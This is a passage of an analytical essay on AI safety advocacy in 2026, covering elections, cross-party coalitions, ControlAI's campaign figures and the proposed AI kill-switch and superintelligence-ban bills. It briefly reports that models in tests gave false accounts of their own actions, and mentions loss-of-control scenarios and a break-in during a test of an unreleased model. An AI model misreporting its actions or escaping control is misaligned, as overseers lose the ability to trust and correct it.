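Someone can vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill, the noise or the loss of farmland without having thought about superintelligence. The results therefore give new members of Congress a strong reason to act on power costs but a much weaker one to require safety audits. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated public anger about data centres, and about AI systems that might take jobs "and maybe kill us all". Fear of catastrophe may well be part of that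 anger, but the November results don't show how large a part.

### Whether only electoral pressure will work

In April 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that only an enforced international ban can stop superintelligence. He thinks local victories barely help, since a superintelligence built in another country would kill people just as easily, and banning data centres from one state may only keep electricity cheaper there. He makes no argument about elections. He reports being pleasantly surprised by politicians, some of whom added limits on chip exports to a proposed data centre ban after he pointed out that it lacked them.

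The electoral argument comes from a reply, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (Kuperman, 2026). Kuperman asks how such a law could pass without a political movement behind it, and says that Congress does not reliably pass even popular measures unless inaction threatens its members' re-election. For example, most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and since 1999 more have favoured ending the Cuban embargo than keeping it, yet the federal marijuana ban and the embargo both remain. AI legislation is even harder to pass, because the subject is complicated and a rich industry will spend on elections whether or not its critics do. Kuperman concludes that advocates should focus less on persuading politicians and more on electing different ones.

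The examples show that popularity isn't enough, which fits what happened in Congress in September, but they don't show that election campaigns would have succeeded where popularity failed. Kuperman's third example, asbestos, even suggests that such campaigns may not be necessary. Congress gave an environmental agency fuller powers in 2016, and the agency banned the main remaining type of asbestos in 2024. Kuperman mentions no election that was decided by the issue.

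Kuperman's plan is to get Dustin Moskovitz elected president. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and finances much AI safety work. One commenter objected that a 10% chance of persuading a likely winner to accept a treaty is worth more than a 1% chance of electing a committed outsider. Kuperman answered that advocates can do both, and that politicians won't listen until they see that voters care. The point about voters is fair, but advocates can't give the same money and volunteer time to both a long-shot candidate and a promising one.

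### The charge of buying policy

Running the movement's richest donor for president would also confirm what the movement's critics already say. White told KERA News that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If a legislator receives Public First's help and then votes for rules that Anthropic already follows, it will look as though Anthropic paid for the vote, even if the rules are good.

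Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. This restriction does less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work, which frees other donors' money for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that spent heavily to support Bores, according to Axios.

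Safety groups could refuse all money from AI companies and their executives, but they would have much less to spend. In July, Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000, while Leading the Future had $31 million. Another protection, which would let the groups keep this money, is to support only candidates who have already committed to a position on AI. Bores could answer the charge more easily than most, because New York's legislature had passed his bill months before Public First existed.

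## Building and keeping coalitions

Super PACs are fairly inactive after an election, but the legislators they helped or attacked serve for years, so campaigners need allies who will stay involved. Experts and the public work well together because they have different strengths. A researcher who has tested AI models can tell a staffer which clause would reduce the risk, and anyone can check the researcher's credentials. But a few hundred researchers can't unseat a legislator. Unions and churches have members in nearly every district, and some of those members will keep turning up for years.

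According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, thinks her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers by itself. She thinks it could make them nervous if other unions, religious groups and allies from the other party joined it.

### Why allies stay together

Weible and Ingold (2018), in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, define an advocacy coalition as an alliance of people around a shared policy goal. The main theory of these alliances is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed in the 1980s. Sabatier thought that shared beliefs hold allies together. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three levels of belief:

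| Level | What it covers | Example from AI politics |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Basic values, such as equality or national loyalty | A socialist and a nationalist will probably never agree |
| Policy core | The general approach to one subject | Government, not companies, should set limits on AI |
| Secondary | Details of a policy | Which agency should audit developers, and how large the fines should be |

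In the framework, people who share policy core beliefs tend to work together for years and can bargain over secondary beliefs. They rarely change their deep core beliefs, so a campaigner who tries to change an ally's is wasting time.

Sabatier and Weible say in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* that the framework is meant for problems that involve conflicting goals, technical disputes and several levels of government, as AI clearly does. Studies disagree about whether allies need to share core beliefs, since trust and money also bring people together. In *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues point out that the framework was built for mature subjects, and ask whether it holds for new ones such as fracking. AI is newer still, and many politicians have not settled on a side.

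The framework also predicts that people will exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, partly because they remember losses better than gains. Weible and Nohrstedt call this the "devil shift". It can help a coalition recruit, but it makes compromise harder.

Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy, who studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, distinguish coalitions formed for one event from enduring ones, which need ways to make decisions, share resources and hold members to their promises. Public Welfare Foundation (2025) adds that alliances of convenience suit quick mobilisation, and that some become stable over time.

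### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to keep a similar moratorium in the Senate's version. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. StateScoop reports that more than 260 of the legislators signed one letter and the attorneys general sent another.

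Some of these people wanted to protect children, while others wanted to protect artists or states' rights. They didn't have to agree on what an AI law should contain, because they were only asking Congress to leave state laws alone.

Shortly before the vote, Cruz offered a deal to Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the moratorium's first opponents. The deal would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn agreed. This could have split the opposition, because the deal gave child-safety campaigners and musicians much of what they wanted while probably still blocking state laws on catastrophic risk.

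Conservative media helped to stop the moratorium. The Verge reports that Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump, rang Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. on the Monday and asked to take over the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*, to attack it. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day. She, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99–1 at around 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

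Cruz said the deal would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept to it. In PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, he blames China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but doesn't mention the Republican governors. This looks like a clear example of the "devil shift", the tendency of political actors to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice.

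The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium makes the opposition look stronger than it was. CalMatters (2025) attributes the result to a handful of Republican dissenters, a slim Republican majority and united Democrats. Republicans held 53 seats, so with every Democrat opposed, four defectors were enough. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, its supporters had no reason to keep voting for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

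The victory didn't last long. Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a new draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 2025 opponents had agreed only on what to reject, which gave them little basis for a joint response to a milder, bipartisan proposal.

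### Agreeing on a minimum

An alliance that wants a new law needs a demand that every member can support and a legislator can act on. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations sent one to Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They said that any federal framework should include:

- binding safety standards set by the government instead of by AI companies;
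- mandatory, independent audits of advanced models;
- freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

The letter's signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They left other subjects, such as whistleblower protection and children's chatbots, for separate legislation. Malo Bourgon, whose institute wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, signed as an individual. The letter describes its demands as a minimum, so he could sign it without giving up the larger aim.

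The Senate's talks on AI safety stalled later that month despite the letter. Few of the organisations that signed it represented large numbers of voters. Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which have many members, signed, but no trade union or church body did. Unions and church bodies may not have been asked, though several had already signed a much broader statement.

### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

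The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, wanted an alliance that went beyond scientists and celebrities. It gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. Participants did not know who else was coming until they arrived, and the list of names is still private. Nguyen reports that conservative academics and church leaders sat beside union representatives, and that the organisers had tested the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan.

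Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, describes the discussions for a religious organisation that later signed. Participants spent much of their time on jobs, concentrated wealth, human dignity and privacy. This was sensible, because pastors and union officials are more likely to listen to a warning about superintelligence from people who have first listened to their worries.

The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, released on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five headings, according to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The conference text, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), includes:

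- a prohibition on superintelligence, on the same two conditions as the 2025 statement;
- an off-switch for powerful systems;
- tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts;
- criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm;
- no legal personhood for AI.

Every principle had the support of at least 94% of participants, but the organisers had chosen those participants, and signatories endorse only "the spirit" of the principles. That wording lets a teachers' union and an evangelical group sign the same document without negotiating each clause, but it also leaves a legislator unable to tell which of the 33 principles either group would fight for.

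A February poll by Tavern Research found at least 69% support for every principle it tested. To turn that agreement into pressure, the institute ran an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states were electing a senator that November, but the institute, as a charity, could not support candidates.

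Some of the organisers and their allies have since set up a permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. It has a chief executive, more than 50 member organisations, and separate teams for policy, campaign messages and other work. Levi and Murphy would expect an enduring coalition to need this kind of structure. The Coalition also plans to design AI systems and work with governments other than the United States and China, which is a lot for a new organisation.

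### Sanders and Bannon share a stage

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) says the aim was to convince Congress to work faster. The line-up included Weingarten, Blackburn, a Catholic archbishop, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier.

Sanders and Bannon both called for tougher limits on AI companies and attacked the industry's power, but they wanted opposite policies towards China. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off the party's chip supply.

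In Sabatier's terms, this is a dispute about the policy core, because an international treaty would need the cooperation that Bannon wants to end. The two men could still support the same law on audits or company liability. The organisers handled the disagreement well by letting each speak for himself instead of drafting a joint position on China. But people who think only an international agreement can prevent extinction should not count Bannon as an ally on that question.

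*Hit the brakes* (Stan 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the following day. The Assembly may have encouraged her, but so may that month's break-ins and resignations. No Republican leader changed position.

### Choosing messengers

People pay more attention to a warning from someone they already trust. In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that works with both parties, made two adverts with different speakers, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). The advert on Fox News and Newsmax showed Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity, then Bannon talking about lost jobs. The advert on CNN and MSNBC showed the journalist Ezra Klein and Sanders, both talking about jobs. The campaign started the day before the Senate removed the moratorium, too late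 to have had much effect on that vote.

Using different messengers is honest as long as each audience could watch the other advert without feeling deceived. Honesty becomes harder when the groups work together in person. In summer 2026 Renee Spaziani helped organise a protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, alongside a national group called Humans First. Some progressives emailed her beforehand with worries about the group's politics. She learned only on the day, from a journalist, that the group's chair had helped organise Trump's rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, as Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* recounts. Spaziani carried on because she cared about the data centre. Another organiser might have cancelled, so national groups should disclose their leadership to local partners before an event.

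### Who founded Humans First

Humans First faced the most serious accusation of astroturfing made against the movement. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026 with a start-up loan from the center. Zhang and the center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, had been discussing the idea since the previous summer with Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who doubts that AI will cause extinction but fears what it will do to people. Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement, led a right-wing branch, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led a left-wing one.

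The arrangement lasted about a month after the group's public launch in March. In April Humans First announced that it was now a conservative organisation under Kremer. Allen left because he didn't want a partisan group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right use different language and work in completely different ways. In Transformer's view, attacks from the right on the group's funding also played a significant role.

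In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argues that effective altruists built Humans First because conservatives would not trust them directly, and that its website left out its founders. He notes that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. He calls the group a "censorship vehicle", arguing that whoever writes AI safety standards could use them to control what models say.

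Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. "I'm not for sale," she said. But she told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. The group did not answer a question about other funders.

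Schachtel is right about the group's origins. Professional advocates designed it, paid for its start and looked for a conservative to lead half of it. An organiser at a New York town hall in March told Spitfire News about the center's role when asked, so they did not hide this completely. But few people who come to a town hall will ask, and a group that calls itself grassroots should say on its website who started it.

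The charge is much weaker against the people who turned up. Most of the Kenilworth protesters knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and they had been fighting data centres for their own reasons. One critic claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of the group's protesters were AI-generated. Schachtel offers little evidence of a plan to censor anyone, though a legislator could fairly ask who would write the safety standards and whether those standards would cover political speech. Transformer discloses that its own funding comes mainly from Coefficient Giving.

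Criticism of Humans First grew even after it dropped its progressive half. Nathan Leamer, who helps run Leading the Future's advocacy arm, compared Kremer to the general who led the storming of the Bastille. Kremer says that AI companies have bought off everybody they can in Washington. But the group kept its access to Trump's supporters, more than 60 of whom signed its May letter asking him to have powerful models examined and approved before release. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Most progressives would find the visa restrictions hard to accept.

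Humans in Control (2026) began in January 2026, the same month as Humans First, and is still trying to work across parties. It says openly that its ultimate aim is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, so new members know what they are joining. The group is too new to show whether its approach will last.

### What pulls allies apart

The Future of Life Institute's Ben Cumming says that Bannon, Sanders, Glenn Beck and Ralph Nader are "fighting for the same thing". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that such allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. This difference is fine while everyone wants the same bill, but a legislator can divide the group by offering one member what it wants, as Cruz tried to do with Blackburn. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, refused such a trade in advance, telling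 Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good law on children's online safety. People who fear extinction should likewise promise parents that they won't give up child protection to win an audit clause.

Some of the left's objections concern who would enforce a law. Spitfire News points out that Humans First supported a Florida bill on children's use of chatbots that would probably require age checks, while almost everyone at the group's New York town hall said they feared mass surveillance. The Spitfire News reporter also warns that a Republican administration would decide how to apply any federal law the two sides passed together. Progressives can reduce that risk, though not remove it, by asking for narrow powers and independent auditors.

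Allies also disagree about whether to pause AI or regulate it. Several organisations that want a pause or a ban, including ControlAI and PauseAI, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) but not the letter to the Senate. Days before that letter, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators were also divided over how far to go. A group that wants a ban can support audits as a first step, provided its partners don't tell legislators that audits would solve the problem.

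Money from AI companies is harder to compromise on. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only its original $20 million, a quarter of the total. By November Gage put Anthropic's gifts at $40 million. Humans First has asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic. Politicians who sign can't stop Public First's super PACs from buying adverts on their behalf.

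The New Orleans organisers avoided the problem by inviting nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said that companies' size and money tend to make their view dominant in any room. Excluding companies protected the Declaration from the charge that Anthropic had bought it, but it also meant that nobody who would have to comply with the principles could point out which ones were unworkable.

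The meeting's secrecy has similar advantages and drawbacks. A union leader can try out an agreement with a Trump supporter without first defending it to angry members. But Schachtel used the private meetings as evidence of a hidden operation. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism at the time for promoting AI "doom". Organisers could keep the discussion private and still publish who paid for the meeting, who drafted the text and how the participants changed it.

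### The atomic scientists of 1945 and 1946

The closest precedent for an alliance of experts and citizens against a dangerous technology is the one that formed weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers run the American atomic energy program and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. A House committee held one day of hearings and added a second only after scientists protested. J. Robert Oppenheimer and other senior scientists supported the bill, but it infuriated many of their younger colleagues at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

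The younger scientists formed local associations, joined them into what became the Federation of American Scientists, and sent members to Washington to explain nuclear physics to Congress. They also helped set up the National Committee on Atomic Information, through which dozens of labour, religious, farm and educational organisations passed the scientists' material to their members.

They had one clear demand, civilian control, and a senator who could deliver it. Brien McMahon of Connecticut chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, so his rival bill could bypass the military affairs committee. In early 1946, after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving the armed forces more say. After many letters of protest, the senators agreed on a weaker version of his proposal. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

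The scientists got a civilian commission, but the act also imposed strict secrecy rules that many of them disliked. Their larger aim was international control of atomic weapons, which required Soviet agreement, and negotiations at the United Nations had reached deadlock by the end of the year. The wider alliance then faded. Its members had won their shared demand, and Cold War loyalty investigations made scientists more cautious about politics. The federation shrank but survived, because it had its own members and a purpose beyond one bill. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which some of the Chicago scientists founded in 1945, is still published.

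AI campaigners have had no event like Hiroshima to convince the public, and their opponents include some of the world's richest companies. McMahon's committee is the most useful parallel. Ruben Gallego's proposed select committee on AI could give a sympathetic senator the same advantage McMahon had, if its members could send a bill to the floor. The scientists' failure to secure international control is a warning for those who want a treaty on superintelligence, since even a very successful domestic campaign did little to change Moscow's position.

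### The Conservative Environment Network

A coalition can also shrink because its members lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network is a British group that promotes environmental policies within the Conservative Party. Its parliamentary caucus had more than 130 MPs before the general election of July 2024 and 49 afterwards.

The network's caucus lost most of its members because voters rejected the Conservative Party, largely for reasons unrelated to the environment. The party fell from the 365 seats it won in 2019 to 121, but the caucus's share of Conservative MPs rose from a little over a third to about 40%, so the network had kept its appeal within the party.

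Having 40% of Conservative MPs as members did not let the network control the party's policy. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which almost every Conservative MP had supported in 2008. An MP gives up very little by joining a caucus, and a new leader who thinks the opposite position will win votes can ignore the caucus.

A cross-party group depends less on the result of any single election. ControlAI has supporters in several British parties, including some members of the House of Lords, who don't have to win elections. But a group inside one party can talk to that party's leaders as a friend, which is also Kremer's argument for keeping Humans First conservative. Separate party groups can combine the two approaches by supporting the same minimum demand, as the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen did in the letter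 to the Senate.

American AI campaigners now have a milder version of the network's problem. Gage finds that the Republicans Public First backed in 2026 mostly lost, while the Democrats it backed won. Overriding a Trump veto of any AI law will take many Republican votes, so the campaigners' most urgent job in January is to find new Republican allies before the party settles its position.

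## Judging whether the effort changed anything

ControlAI and its supporters have clearly produced signatures, debates and an amendment in the British Parliament. But neither Parliament nor Congress has passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, and the burst of AI bills in Washington in 2026 had several possible causes. Donors and volunteers who want to know whether they spent their time well have to judge from mostly preliminary results.

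### From a meeting to safer companies

Advocates usually hope that each result will lead to a bigger one, but the links between them are loose.

| Result | Why a bigger result may not follow |
|---|---|
| A meeting | Almost every office is polite to visitors |
| A signature | It costs little and often commits the signer to no particular bill |
| A speech | The speaker may have no influence over ministers or committee chairs |
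| A debate | Most debates end without a binding decision |
| A bill or amendment | Leaders can refuse to schedule a vote |
| A vote | The other chamber can reject the text, and a president can veto it |
| A law | It may require only what companies already do |
| Changed company conduct | The change may not affect the most dangerous work |

By May 2026, ControlAI's British campaign had led to more than 160 meetings, 125 signatures, two Lords debates, one amendment and no votes. Some drop from one stage to the next is normal, since Parliament holds far more debates than it passes laws. But these numbers would be the same whether the campaign was close to success or had already got as far as it ever would.

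Results can also come without the steps a group expected to come first, so a group can miss every target it set and still have helped. For example, the Center for AI Policy lobbied for outside audits, and after it closed, the White House demanded them without any vote in Congress.

Even a new law may not reduce the risk. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists pending federal bills, including plans to license private organisations to evaluate AI models. People involved in the drafting had mentioned possible conditions, such as requiring evaluators to be for-profit companies and barring them from taking money from funders with ties to AI developers. The funding rule would protect evaluators' independence, but the for-profit rule would exclude METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in. An advocate who checked only whether an audit law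 had passed would count the law as a success despite this exclusion.

### Working out what caused a result

Crediting a campaign with a result requires estimating what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose a bill had a 40% chance of appearing anyway, and a campaign raised it to 50% without deterring any sponsor. If the bill appears, the probability that the campaign made the difference is (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%. The campaigners may have met the sponsor and supplied a draft whether or not the campaign made the difference, so they will naturally feel responsible even when the bill would have appeared without them.

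Timing can rule out a cause but rarely proves one, because in a busy year almost any bill follows soon after some briefing, protest or news story. Legislators' accounts help more, but they depend on what someone asked and when. When Bernie Sanders announced his superintelligence ban in September, he said it would be irresponsible to let companies continue if their leaders admitted they were losing control. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports that after the election he told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue and that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up". Both accounts may be true, since the first explains his own bill and the second his colleagues' interest.

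Comparing legislators or countries that a campaign reached with those it did not gives stronger evidence. Random assignment is best, as in the Michigan experiment on phone calls, but no AI campaign appears to have published such a test. The next best is to compare one campaign with others.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's work in Britain with eight other campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. They also declared an "obvious potential conflict of interest". Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They published their figures and invited criticism, so anyone can redo the calculation.

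The table compares ControlAI with six of the eight campaigns. It leaves out the other two because they did not recruit members of a legislature. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. A staff-month is one person working on Parliament for one month.

| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Parliamentary staff | Signatories per month | Per staff-month |
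|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | About 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | About 50 | 36 | 0.5–2 | 1.4 | 0.7–2.8 |
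| Results UK, against poverty | More than 375 | 480 | 6–8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 180 | 3–5 | 0.7 | 0.1–0.2 |

The Big Ask was the fastest campaign, and ControlAI's was second. ControlAI did much better than the Big Ask per staff-month, because the Big Ask's organiser, Friends of the Earth, had far more people working on Parliament. Zero Hour was more efficient than ControlAI if it had fewer than about 1.4 people on parliamentary work, but the number it actually had is a rough guess.

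ControlAI looks less exceptional under other reasonable ways of counting. Only about 46 of its signatories were MPs, or 2.9 a month. Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate (192 in 66 months), while the People's Pledge recruited 7.3 a month. MPs are probably the better measure for a campaign that wants a UK-wide law, since the Commons can usually overrule the Lords and devolved members have no vote at Westminster. Starting the count in September 2024, when García Martínez says her team began asking for signatures, also lowers ControlAI's rate for all signatories to about 6.3 a month, behind the People's Pledge.

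Short campaigns also have an advantage over long ones, because the most sympathetic legislators tend to sign first. ControlAI's recruitment slowed after its first year. Comparing every campaign's first 16 months would be fairer, but the published figures cover only whole campaigns.

The two authors rate what ControlAI asked of legislators as "high", the same as Zero Hour's request to back a specific bill. That seems generous, since ControlAI's statement names no bill and asks the government to keep a promise it has already made. They call signing a parliamentary motion, as the Big Ask's supporters did, a low commitment in the text but rate it "moderate-high" in the table. They rate the People's Pledge as only "moderate", although 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions in October 2011 to vote for a referendum. Not all of those MPs had necessarily signed the pledge, but defying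 the party is a much greater commitment than signing.

ControlAI has a better case that its issue was unfamiliar. When it started, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. By contrast, Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. But an unfamiliar issue also has some advantages, because parties have not yet told their members what to think about it. ControlAI also benefited from steady news coverage of AI, which may have persuaded some of the legislators the campaign counts as its successes.

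On balance, ControlAI recruited legislators unusually quickly for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but the figures do not show that it was the most efficient campaign. They are even weaker evidence of its chance of changing the law. The Big Ask's 412 signatures preceded the Climate Change Act. Zero Hour has about twice as many supporters as ControlAI, yet in January 2025 MPs voted to adjourn the debate on its bill. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group had the fewest signatories, yet the Conservative leader has since promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Pressure from the rival party Reform UK may better explain that promise. The comparison includes only well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so it can't show how often a campaign with 125 signatures achieves nothing.

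Results from Canada, where ControlAI's method was also tried, make it less likely that its British success was a fluke. Samuel Buteau, writing as Ishual (2026), reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he has briefed more than 135 Canadian legislators since July 2025, and that more than 40 now publicly support the campaign. With one person doing most of the work, that is roughly 2.5 supporters per staff-month, close to the British figure, even though the Canadian statement calls for a ban on superintelligence. Buteau's colleagues helped, and AI was in the news far more by then, so the method may not account for all of the support.

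### What became of the British results

The two Lords debates put concern about extinction on the record but did not change any law. MPs tried to change the law on 18 March 2026 by proposing amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it.

NC12 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It defines an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The power would be useful if a dangerous system were running in Britain, but ministers could not use it to shut down copies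 in American data centres.

lgonza and the co-author call the amendment the first time Parliament has considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. In the same passage, they say that the House had not yet considered it, which was still true in May. Governments with a majority can normally defeat amendments they dislike, so NC12 needed ministers' support. They had shown little sympathy for stronger measures by September, when they rejected Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence.

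ControlAI has a strong claim to have caused the amendment. It helped write the text, several of the sponsors had already signed its statement, and few other groups were asking MPs for such powers. It would be much harder to credit ControlAI with a future British law, because ministers would also have heard from companies, voters and other governments.

### The kill-switch bill

In Washington, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let homeland security officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

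Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) sets out the terms of the bill, which would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

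The bill would probably not have covered the break-in that seems, from the timing, to have inspired it. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that companies offer to others, while the break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. This mismatch suggests that the sponsors had already written much of the text and that the break-in mainly affected when they introduced it.

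In 2023, Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems. The following year, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that a campaign led by IBM and Meta had caused key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Anyone who measured the effect of the early warnings in 2024 might have concluded that it was fading, but Lieu introduced his bill two years later.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu said Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts on 3 January. The Republican leaders who had refused to hurry in September still controlled the calendar, so he will probably have to reintroduce it. He will be better placed to promote it then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November.

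### The superintelligence ban and the proposed committees

The bill that Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September is far more ambitious. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

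The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. In tests, models have already given false accounts of their actions, so the bill, read strictly, might ban products now on sale. Even some supporters of AI safety rules had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

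After the election, Senate Democrats considered how to organise their work on AI. In a letter of 19 November, John Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Chris Van Hollen prefers a bipartisan committee of both chambers. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, also favours a joint committee, because of the danger from AI that automates AI research.

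A committee could build expertise but might have little power. The House's select committee on climate, which ran from 2019 to 2022, could publish recommendations but could not send a bill to the floor. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, say that Schumer wasted an opportunity in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's work on AI in private. Public hearings would make it easier to trace which arguments persuaded senators.

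### Weighing the explanations

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
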